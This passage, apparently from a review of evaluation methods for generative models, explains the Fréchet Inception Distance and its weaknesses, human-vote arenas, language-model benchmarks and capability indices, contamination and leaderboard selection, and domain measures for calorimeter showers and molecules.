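The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2017, does use real images. To compute it, researchers

1. take a large set of real images, usually the training set, and generate about 50,000 new ones;
2. shrink or enlarge every image to 299 by 299 pixels and pass it through Inception-V3;
3. record the 2,048 numbers in the layer just before the network decides on a category;
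4. apply the Fréchet formula given earlier to the means and covariances of these numbers for the real and the generated images.

A lower FID is better. A generator can get a poor FID because the network's features for its images are unlike those for real images, which tends to shift the means, or because its images lack variety, which shrinks the covariances.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, write that FID was appealing partly because it was simple and quick to compute, and because early studies found that it agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of image quality. Developers who had together trained more than 10,000 models told the team that a high FID reliably signals a failed training run, and that FID is dependable for following a run's progress or adjusting a model's settings.

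Unlike the challenge, FID had no organiser to run every test, so each team computed its own scores. Differences in software and sample size made those scores hard to compare, as earlier sections described. The table shows how large the effect can be. Every number is the FID of a StyleGAN2 generator, and all the numbers in a column come from the same generator.

| How the researchers computed FID | Human faces | Cats |
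|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 of each | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 of each | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| 50,000 of each, another library's copy of Inception-V3 | 3.69 | 6.64 |

The first three rows show the small-sample bias described earlier. Bischoff and colleagues found that FID needed more than about 2,000 samples to clearly separate generated images from real ones, while the sliced Wasserstein distance and the classifier test needed fewer. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* reports that resizing alone can shift FID by several points on identical data. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* reports that FID also reacts to JPEG compression, and that in extreme cases degrading the images can improve the score.

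Researchers can remove these differences by agreeing on 50,000 images, one copy of the network and one way to resize, but this cannot change what the network responds to.

### Better scores without better images

None of the 1,000 categories that Inception-V3 learned to tell apart is "person" or "face", so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues investigated what FID measures on generated portraits. They took the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and calculated which parts of it most influenced FID. These were mostly outside the face, in places where the network had detected a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

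This suggested a way to lower FID without improving any image. The team generated portraits at random and discarded some until the network detected bow ties, seat belts and all its other categories as often in the remaining portraits as in the real ones. This lowered FID by 8 to 11% across five datasets.

The researchers then generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each a weight that set how likely it was to be picked. They adjusted the weights to make the FID of the selection as low as possible, then used them to draw 50,000 images. With the same generator, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for photographs of places. The researchers remark that a 60% improvement would count as a major breakthrough and should be obvious to the eye, but they could see no clear difference. When they calculated the Fréchet distance with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures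 with captions, instead of Inception-V3, it fell by only 4% for faces and 11% for places.

The Kernel Inception Distance, which replaces the Fréchet formula but keeps the network, fell by at least 87% on all five datasets, so the fault was in the network's features rather than the formula.

Training can also make a generator more likely to produce such images, without anyone deliberately selecting them. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose second network, which evaluates its images, had already been trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at a similar FID and similar diversity, and Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted. The CLIP version of the distance correctly rated StyleGAN2 as better. Projected FastGAN had probably learned from its second network to reproduce the details that ImageNet classifiers respond to.

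The team therefore trusts FID to compare versions of one model, but not to compare models with sufficiently different designs or training. Most papers that propose a new kind of generator need the second comparison.

### What people thought of the images

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues tested the ranking on a large scale. They collected images from 41 generators trained on four datasets and paid more than 1,000 people to judge them. In each trial, a person saw one image and had to say whether it was real or generated. They gathered 207,000 answers and scored each generator by how often people were wrong.

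Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of faces, they did about as well as GANs. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models, even on ImageNet, where Inception-V3 should have worked best.

The data did not support three explanations for the disagreement between FID and people's judgements that would not involve a flaw in FID. Most diffusion models were closer to the real images in diversity than GigaGAN, a GAN with a better FID, so a lack of variety, which people did not judge, did not explain the diffusion models' worse scores. The data also did not suggest that people mistook rare but real scenes for fakes. Finally, the team found no conclusive evidence of pixel-by-pixel copies from any model on the three larger datasets.

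The network remained a possible cause, so Stein and colleagues tried eight others. For any given network, the Fréchet and kernel distances produced nearly the same ranking, but the choice of network made a much bigger difference. They recommended DINOv2, which was trained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images, because distances based on it agreed far better with people's answers. They chose it using those same answers, so the agreement needs checking on other generators.

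A better network may not solve the whole problem. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore texture and sharpness, because a blurred dog should still be labelled a dog. People notice faults in either immediately. According to the paper, versions of FID based on CLIP and DINO have the same limitation.

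### What image researchers use now

FID is still the standard. *AdvFD* (August 2026) calls Fréchet distances standard tools for evaluating image generators, and *MIND* (2026) calls FID the de facto standard and proposes a successor, the Monge Inception Distance. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* observes that when a measure has proved flawed, researchers have typically replaced it with another single number.

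Researchers can no longer use FID to tell whether the best generators have reached the quality of real photographs. Yang and colleagues computed the FID between ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and its training images and got 1.68. Lower scores are better, and several recent generators have scored below 1.68, including one at 1.01. A perfect generator would produce images as varied as new photographs, so a score well below 1.68 indicates that a generator matches the statistics of the training set's Inception-V3 features more closely than new photographs do.

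Yang and colleagues then made FID itself the goal of training. Sample size had been the obstacle, because a generator learns from perhaps 1,000 images at a time and FID needs tens of thousands. They kept running averages of the means and covariances over many earlier images, but adjusted the generator using only the latest images. This brought FID down to 0.72.

They also proposed a broader measure, FDr⁶. For each of six networks, it divides the generator's distance from the training images by the distance of the validation images:

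ratio = distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training).

FDr⁶ is the average of the six ratios, so real images score exactly 1. The table shows the results after the team trained one generator further on different networks.

| Images | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Original generator | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Further training on Inception-V3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
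| Further training on SigLIP, which matches images with text | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Further training on Inception-V3, SigLIP and MAE together | 0.94 | 4.20 |

The version trained on Inception-V3 had the best FID, but versions trained on newer networks produced better pictures, in which objects had a more convincing structure. Some of these versions had a worse FID than the original generator. Training another generator, JiT-B, on Inception-V3 improved FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened FDr⁶ from 15.65 to 22.48.

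FDr⁶ is not neutral either, because the generator in the last row was trained using three of the six networks that score it. CLIP is a fairer check because none of these versions used it in training. Measured with CLIP, the ratio fell from 23.3 to 9.8, so the images did improve, but they were still almost ten times as far from the training images as real ones were. People also preferred the improved generators to the originals, but they preferred real photographs to the best generator in the study. Yang and colleagues do not regard FDr⁶ as a replacement for human judges, and note that it depends on the choice of networks.

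### The value and price of a flawed standard

FID gave image researchers a common scale for nearly a decade. A team could compute one number for a new generator and see roughly how it compared with others, without paying anyone to look at pictures. Researchers who generate time series or tables have dozens or hundreds of measures but no comparable common scale. Wide use also helped to expose FID's faults. Because FID provided a standard ranking, Stein and colleagues could compare it with people's judgments and show that it misjudged a whole family of models.

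However, FID's errors did not affect all models equally. In the ImageNet challenge, harder photographs lowered every model's score but mostly did not change the ranking. FID favoured generators that reproduced the features an ImageNet classifier detects, so it could rank the wrong model first. Researchers adopted diffusion models despite this bias, but how much it misdirected research is unknown, because nobody can count the promising methods that may have gone unpublished for a poor FID.

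Researchers have also found both standards hard to abandon. Yang and colleagues argue that FID is no longer a good guide, yet they report it, along with the Inception Score, so that readers can compare their results with earlier work. In image recognition, single-guess accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported score in 2026. Volkov and colleagues note that most researchers still compute it with the 2012 labels, and that scores on the corrected labels are not directly comparable with those of the past decade.

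## What have language-model benchmarks solved, and what have they not?

Image researchers tried to score generated images directly with FID. Researchers who compare language models have mostly returned to the approach of the ImageNet challenge, in which every item has an accepted answer and the score is the number of errors.

### From matching text to answering questions

A language model is a generative model that learns the distribution of a large body of text and produces new text from it, one token at a time. Researchers usually evaluate it by giving it a task, such as a multiple-choice question on anatomy or a faulty program to repair, and checking the answer. They could also evaluate it like a generator of patient tables, by comparing a sample of its writing with a sample of human writing.

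Researchers can compare very different models by grading their answers, because they don't need each model's probabilities for the same text, as they would to compare perplexities. They can put an ordinary language model, a diffusion model of text and a commercial system that searches the web in the same table, even if the developers keep the designs secret.

Benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong don't check the distribution of a model's answers. Suppose an exam asks for a common symptom of heart failure. A model that always answers "breathlessness" gets full marks, and so does one that names breathlessness, swollen ankles and fatigue as often as real patients report them. If a hospital asked both models for 1,000 invented case histories, the first might give every patient breathlessness, and the hospital could not have predicted this from the model's exam score.

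Matching the distribution can lower a model's benchmark score. If one web page in ten gives the wrong year for a battle, a model that reproduced web text faithfully would be wrong a tenth of the time, while one that always gave the majority answer would be right. Developers also train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and perplexity does not reflect this stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of benchmark results.

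### Many tests under one protocol

GLUE, from 2018, averaged the scores on nine tests of English, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Teams usually trained a model on each test's training set first. Within about a year the best models had passed the human baseline, and the organisers released a harder version. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which researchers gave to models without special training for the test. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues note in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) that many researchers took good results without such training as stronger evidence of general ability.

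Developers could still choose which results to publish. Stanford researchers built HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, 2022) in response to this selective reporting, according to Agarwal and Jain (2026) in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. The HELM team ran 30 models itself on 42 tasks, with standard prompts and up to seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, robustness and speed. This raised the share of core tasks on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96%.

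Small choices in the protocol change scores, as the method of shrinking images did for FID. If a model replies "B, the femur" and the grading software accepts only "B", a correct answer counts as an error. The wording of the question and the number of worked examples before it can also change scores. When one team makes all these choices for every model, the choices no longer differ from paper to paper, but they can still favour some models.

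HELM scores each task separately, so users can look up the tasks that resemble their own. Saxon and colleagues object that even a large collection of tasks covers only a tiny part of what people might ask a model to do.

Outside such projects, the gaps have returned. Agarwal and Jain collected published results from August 2026 for four leading models, three mid-sized ones and four from India. Of seven general benchmarks, only two had results from all three groups. A missing result can mean that nobody ran the test or that the developer ran it and kept the result private, and readers can't tell which from the public record.

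### Votes and ratings

Many requests, such as "write a poem for my sister", have no right answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets users type any request, shows them replies from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to generated images and videos in *GenAI Arena*. They ran every model with fixed settings and discarded votes cast after a model's name became known.

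The usual way to turn votes into ratings is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each model i a rating Rᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A model rated 1200 should therefore beat one rated 1100 in 64% of votes. To find the ratings, researchers choose the values that make the actual votes most probable. If Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, they maximise

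sum over all pairs of Wᵢⱼ × log(probability that i beats j).

Suppose generator A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. The ratings could be 1200, 1100 and 1000, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in 76% of votes. This is useful because 16 image generators form 120 pairs, and some pairs may get few votes or none. However, the prediction assumes a single number describes each generator. If voters preferred C to A, no set of ratings would fit all three results.

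Some sites began with the Elo system from chess, which uses the same formula but updates the ratings after every match, so the result depends on the order of the matches. Suppose two models start at 1000, each wins once, and the largest possible change per match is 32 points. The winner of the first match rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. When the loser wins the second match, it gains 17.5 points because it was rated lower, and finishes about 3 points ahead. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once and rates the two equally. It doesn't account for ties, so Jiang, Ku and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each model.

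After about eight months, GenAI Arena had collected more than 9,000 votes on three tasks. PlayGround V2.5 led the image generators with 1122 points, ahead of FLUX.1-dev with 1114. An 8-point lead means winning 51% of votes. The margins of error were about 20 points for PlayGround V2.5 and 45 for FLUX.1-dev, so it was still unclear which model was better.

Ratings are also relative. If every generator's rating rose by 500 points, the predicted probabilities would stay the same, so a rating can't show whether even the best generator is good enough. In principle, organisers could include real photographs as another entry, which would provide a real-against-real score.

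Voters see one output per model, so they can't detect a lack of diversity or novelty. A generator that answered every request for a dog with the same superb photograph might win most of its votes, even if the photograph came from its training data.

### A common scale for different benchmarks

Researchers often want to compare models that never took the same test. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapting a technique from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

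1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

The following invented scores show how the method links models. Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1.

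| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 50% |

Model 1's capability equals the easy test's difficulty, and model 3's capability equals the hard test's difficulty. Based on its scores, model 2 is 10 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one. The hard test is therefore 20 points more difficult than the easy one, and model 3 is 20 points more capable than model 1. If models 1 and 3 swapped tests, model 1 should score about 12% on the hard test and model 3 about 88% on the easy one.

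With real data, the fit also estimates each benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply when their capability is near its difficulty, but is less informative about models far above or below it.

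Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

The method describes each model's ability with a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, but it still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in results. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' *time horizons*, which come from different data. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

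A single number like the ECI leaves out differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Someone who needs a model to read X-rays should therefore look at results on images as well as the ECI.

The formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken literally puts a model 33 points above the difficulty level, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. A full fit uses many scores, which dampens the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on the choice of cap.

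### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Agarwal and Jain found no published results on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test, for any of their four leading models. The table compares Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, with the best of those four.

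| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | Best leading model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6 | not reported |
| MATH-500 | 98.6 | not reported |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder successor) | 81.7 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 64.7 |

The last row shows that Sarvam-105B still had a lot of room to improve, although the first two rows alone suggest it had almost none.

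A common scale eases this problem by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but researchers must still write harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the latest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

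### Questions in the training data

Language models learn from large amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*, and it corresponds to copying in a table generator. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems.

Researchers can check for contamination by testing models on new questions of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did with new ImageNet photographs. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little drop. Models that could more easily reproduce the original questions tended to have larger drops,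 which suggests that memorisation was partly responsible.

On ImageNet, nearly all models lost a similar amount of accuracy, so their ranking held. Contamination distorts rankings more, because it raises the scores only of models trained on the questions. Keeping the test secret helps, but Saxon and colleagues cite evidence that developers can overfit even a hidden test if it never changes. They recommend generating new test cases for each evaluation.

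### Choosing which model to submit

Chatbot Arena draws its questions from users, so nobody can memorise a fixed list of answers. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies could still influence the rankings by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

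Picking the best of many noisy results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions, the highest rating is on average about two standard errors above the true value. GenAI Arena's more precise ratings had a standard error of roughly 10 points, so choosing the best of 27 would have added about 20 points, enough to lift the sixth-placed image generator to fourth. The actual gain in Chatbot Arena depends on how many votes each version received and how much the versions differed.

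Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30%. Companies can train on these conversations, and in one experiment doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a test made of similar requests. A higher rating can therefore result from training on the site's conversations rather than from better answers in general.

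### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has *construct validity* if there is good evidence that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A set of mathematical word problems labelled "reasoning" also tests reading and arithmetic, and a model that memorised the solutions could pass without any reasoning. Saxon and colleagues give the example of an answer key, which would score 100% on an exam, as a scholar would, despite being only a piece of paper.

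In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks were presented as tests of abilities whose definitions researchers dispute. Papers on tabular data have a similar problem with "efficacy" and "joint fidelity", labels that sound more precise than the calculations behind them.

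The gap matters most to people who build products. Saxon and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer. A court held the airline liable. Scores on general exams would not have predicted this mistake. The airline could have tested for it by writing down its discount rules and checking the chatbot's replies to awkward customers against them.

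### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method to state how sure it is of a ranking. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Papers on table generators could report such probabilities too, since the leading methods often differ by less than the variation between runs.

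Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is one employer's judgement of one kind of work, but it shows that a record index score does not establish that a model can do a particular job.

METR, which measures time horizons, has struggled to find tasks that are long enough. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* attributes the wide interval to near-saturation, and notes that the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured.

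By November, METR had added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work that needs judgement is harder to measure because a person has to assess each result.

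Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

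Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But the ECI and METR's capability index show no matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

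Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that benchmarks imply models can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as at Google, at an 80% success rate. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on converting ECI scores into time horizons and on comparing different kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found a gap in the same direction when it tested models on its own staff's work.

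### What could carry over to tables, time series and simulations

Running many tests under one protocol is the easiest solution to transfer, because it doesn't require people to judge records. Organisers could choose a set of tables and measures, fix every setting (such as the k in β-recall and the classifier in the two-sample test), and run all the generators themselves. *TabStruct* and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues already do much of this. The results would be comparable, though a hospital would still have to decide which scores matter for its purpose.

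Many questions about a whole generated sample have checkable answers, though few questions about a single record do. In the earlier table of patients, 100% of those with a blood pressure above 140 have hypertension in the real half, compared with 33% in the generated half. One could also check how often the pulse rises by 20 beats within a minute in heart monitor readings, or how much energy reaches each layer of a detector in particle showers.

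Organisers could take the answers from held-out real data and write new questions for each round, so that developers could not tune their generators to a known list. Answers from a second real sample would show how much error to expect from chance. Organisers would still have to choose the questions, just as users of integral probability metrics have to choose a class of test functions, and a generator may be wrong in ways that the questions don't cover.

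Human votes are the hardest solution to transfer. Nobody can tell by eye which of two rows of numbers is the more realistic patient. Cardiologists could compare two heart traces, but they would miss a lack of diversity and copied training data, just as voters do with images. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only wins and losses, so a measure could replace the voters. If generator A beat generator B on 16 of 25 datasets, A would be 100 points ahead. However, the ranking would then depend on the choice of measure, which researchers disagree about.

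A common scale could work for a single quality, such as utility. Each dataset would act as a test with its own difficulty and slope, and the fitted scale could link papers that used partly overlapping datasets. Combining utility, fidelity and novelty on one scale would hide trade-offs. SMOTE, for example, does well on utility but poorly on novelty.

The fit also needs scores that different teams calculated the same way. If each team uses its own procedure, as Rubbi and colleagues found for single-cell data, someone would first have to rerun the generators under one protocol.

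## How have particular fields built measures of their own?

A general distance treats every variable as a number and doesn't use what specialists know about the data. Physicists, for example, know how a particle loses energy in a detector, and chemists know how many bonds a carbon atom can form. Particle physicists, chemists, weather forecasters and time-series researchers have built measures or benchmarks for their own data, with varying success.

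### Particle showers and jets

When a fast particle hits dense material, it sets off a cascade of further particles called a shower. A *calorimeter* is the part of a detector that stops these particles and records how much energy they leave in each of its many cells. Physicists compare their measurements with simulated showers from Geant4, a program that follows the particles through the material step by step. Geant4 is slow, so physicists train generators on its output to produce similar showers faster. Physicists also generate *jets*, narrow sprays of particles from a collision.

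A shower can have 40,500 energy values, but physicists mostly care about quantities calculated from them, such as the total energy, the energy in each layer, and the shower's centre and width. A distance computed over all the values gives these quantities no special weight.

In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023) set out what physicists need from a measure. It should detect losses of both realism and diversity, account for relations between variables, and be easy to interpret. It should also give the same result when repeated, work on different kinds of data, and be reasonably quick to compute.

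They applied several candidate measures to simulated jets that they had distorted in known ways, describing each jet by 36 physical features. The table shows how many standard errors separated the scores of the distorted and undistorted jets. A higher number means the measure detected the distortion more clearly.

| Measure | Tail of the jet masses removed | Jet masses blurred | Particle momenta blurred |
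|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 66 | 580 | 64 |
| MMD | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| Wasserstein distance, jet mass only | 7 | 37 | 4 |
| Wasserstein distance, all features | 0.06 | 6 | 0.9 |

The Fréchet distance was the most sensitive to all seven distortions in the study. A classifier trained on the particles themselves easily detected the blurred momenta, with an AUC of 0.93, but reached only 0.50 for the missing tail and 0.52 for the blurred masses. The missing tail is hard to detect partly because few jets lie in it. If the tail held 2% of the jets, even the best possible classifier would be right only 51% of the time.

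In a simpler test with two variables, the Fréchet distance did not detect two mixtures of normal distributions that had the correct means and covariances. MMD detected both, though one only barely. Kansal and colleagues therefore recommended reporting both distances on physical features, under the names Fréchet physics distance (FPD) and kernel physics distance (KPD), along with Wasserstein distances for single features. Features from a neural network worked about as well, but physical features are easier to interpret and don't depend on the format of the data.

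Two jet generators looked almost equally good in plots, and their Wasserstein distances for jet mass, 0.54 and 0.56 thousandths, were too close to separate them. Their FPDs were 0.30 and 0.66 thousandths, compared with 0.08 for real jets, so one was clearly better, but neither was perfect.

### The CaloChallenge

The CaloChallenge, a community competition that began in 2022, turned measures like these into a benchmark. *CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) describes four datasets of showers with 368 to 40,500 cells. Teams trained their models on one set of Geant4 showers and submitted generated showers, which the organisers compared with a second Geant4 set. The organisers scored all 59 submissions, from 31 models, with the same code and timed the generators on the same computers.

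The table shows some of the results for photons, the simplest dataset. The AUC is for a classifier trained on the cell energies, and FPD and KPD are in thousandths.

| Source of the showers | AUC | FPD | KPD | Precision | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | 0.499 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| CaloDiffusion | 0.635 | 0.65 | −0.01 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| CaloINN | 0.626 | 3.90 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
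| CaloMan | 1.000 | 141 | 11.1 | 0.89 | 612 |

CaloMan shows why physicists did not rely on precision and density alone. A classifier could separate CaloMan's showers from real ones perfectly, yet CaloMan had better precision than Geant4 and an implausibly high density. Its recall was only 0.01, meaning that its showers covered almost none of the variety in real ones. KPD could not distinguish CaloDiffusion's showers from real ones, although FPD and the classifier could.

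The classifier scores and the comparisons of physical features generally ranked the submissions similarly, with some exceptions. For pions, the model DNNCaloSim had the best score from the classifier trained on cell energies, but several others beat it on FPD and KPD. The classifiers were also imperfect. For some submissions, the classifier did better with the physical features than with the cell energies, which an ideal classifier could never do because the features are calculated from the cell energies.

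No model was best overall. Diffusion models and their relatives made the most realistic showers but were slow, while GANs were fast but less realistic. Krause and colleagues don't think experiments should simply adopt the top model. For example, errors in a shower's shape that would matter in a detector with fine cells may not matter in one with coarser cells.

Physicists still use the benchmark. *Ultra Fast Calorimeter Simulation with Generative Machine Learning on FPGAs* (2026) calls the benchmark's datasets a standard testbed, and *Lantern* (2026) runs the official evaluation code unmodified. Some comparisons may be uneven, though. *Lantern* describes a classifier with 512 units in each hidden layer, but it takes the AUCs of older models from the challenge report, which describes a classifier with 2,048 units in each.

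Huang and Sun (2026) report some of the newest results in *CaloArt*. The table shows their figures for the dataset with 6,480 cells. CaloDREAM was in the original challenge, and its successor CaloDREAM++ comes from *A universal vision transformer for fast calorimeter simulations* (2026).

| Source of the showers | AUC, physical features | AUC, cells | AUC, cells with a stronger network | FPD (thousandths) | Milliseconds per shower |
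|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geant4 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10.7 | not reported |
| CaloDREAM | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.681 | 25.0 | 74 |
| CaloDREAM++ | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.683 | 16.0 | 34 |
| CaloArt | 0.508 | 0.526 | 0.632 | 14.1 | 10 |

The weaker classifiers can now barely tell the best generated showers from real ones, but the stronger network, which uses each cell's position, still distinguishes them. Its result for CaloArt varied by 0.068 between training runs, so CaloArt's lead on that measure is uncertain. On the largest dataset, the stronger network reached an AUC of at least 0.80 against all three models. CaloArt's FPD on that dataset was about twice CaloDREAM's, but CaloArt was 16 times as fast.

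The shared protocol has not produced a single accepted score. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, argue that no one tool is best at detecting every fault. They recommend combining checks of physical quantities, overall distances and classifiers. A classifier can also locate faults. If it gives a shower a probability C of being real, then

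density of real showers / density of generated showers ≈ C / (1 − C).

A value of C = 0.8 means that the generator produces showers of this kind only a quarter as often as it should.

### Molecules

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. Ethanol is CCO and dimethyl ether is COC. The two strings contain the same letters, but ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas, so a distance that only counted letters would miss the difference. Every molecule must also obey rules that software can check, such as the number of bonds an atom can form.

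This led to three simple measures:

- validity = valid strings / all generated strings;
- uniqueness = distinct valid molecules / valid strings;
- novelty = distinct valid molecules absent from the training data / distinct valid molecules.

If 90 of a generator's 100 strings are valid, and these describe 81 distinct molecules, 27 of them in the training data, then its validity and uniqueness are both 90% and its novelty is 67%. But none of these measures how closely the molecules resemble the training data. A program that wrote ever longer chains of carbon (C, CC, CCC and so on) would have perfect validity and uniqueness and almost perfect novelty, but would be useless for finding drugs.

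Preuer, Renz and colleagues (2018) proposed the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) as a measure of resemblance. ChemNet is a neural network trained to predict how molecules behave in about 6,000 biological tests. The FCD applies the Fréchet formula to the network's internal description of each molecule, so it reflects both chemical structure and likely biological effects.

Two benchmarks combine these measures with fixed training data. One of them, GuacaMol (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2019), uses about 1.6 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of molecules with known biological activity. It converts the FCD to a score of exp(−0.2 × FCD), so 1 is the best score. The table shows four of GuacaMol's baselines.

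| Generator | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | FCD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the training data | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.929 |
| LSTM (a neural network that writes SMILES strings) | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.863 |
| Tree search that builds molecules atom by atom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.015 |

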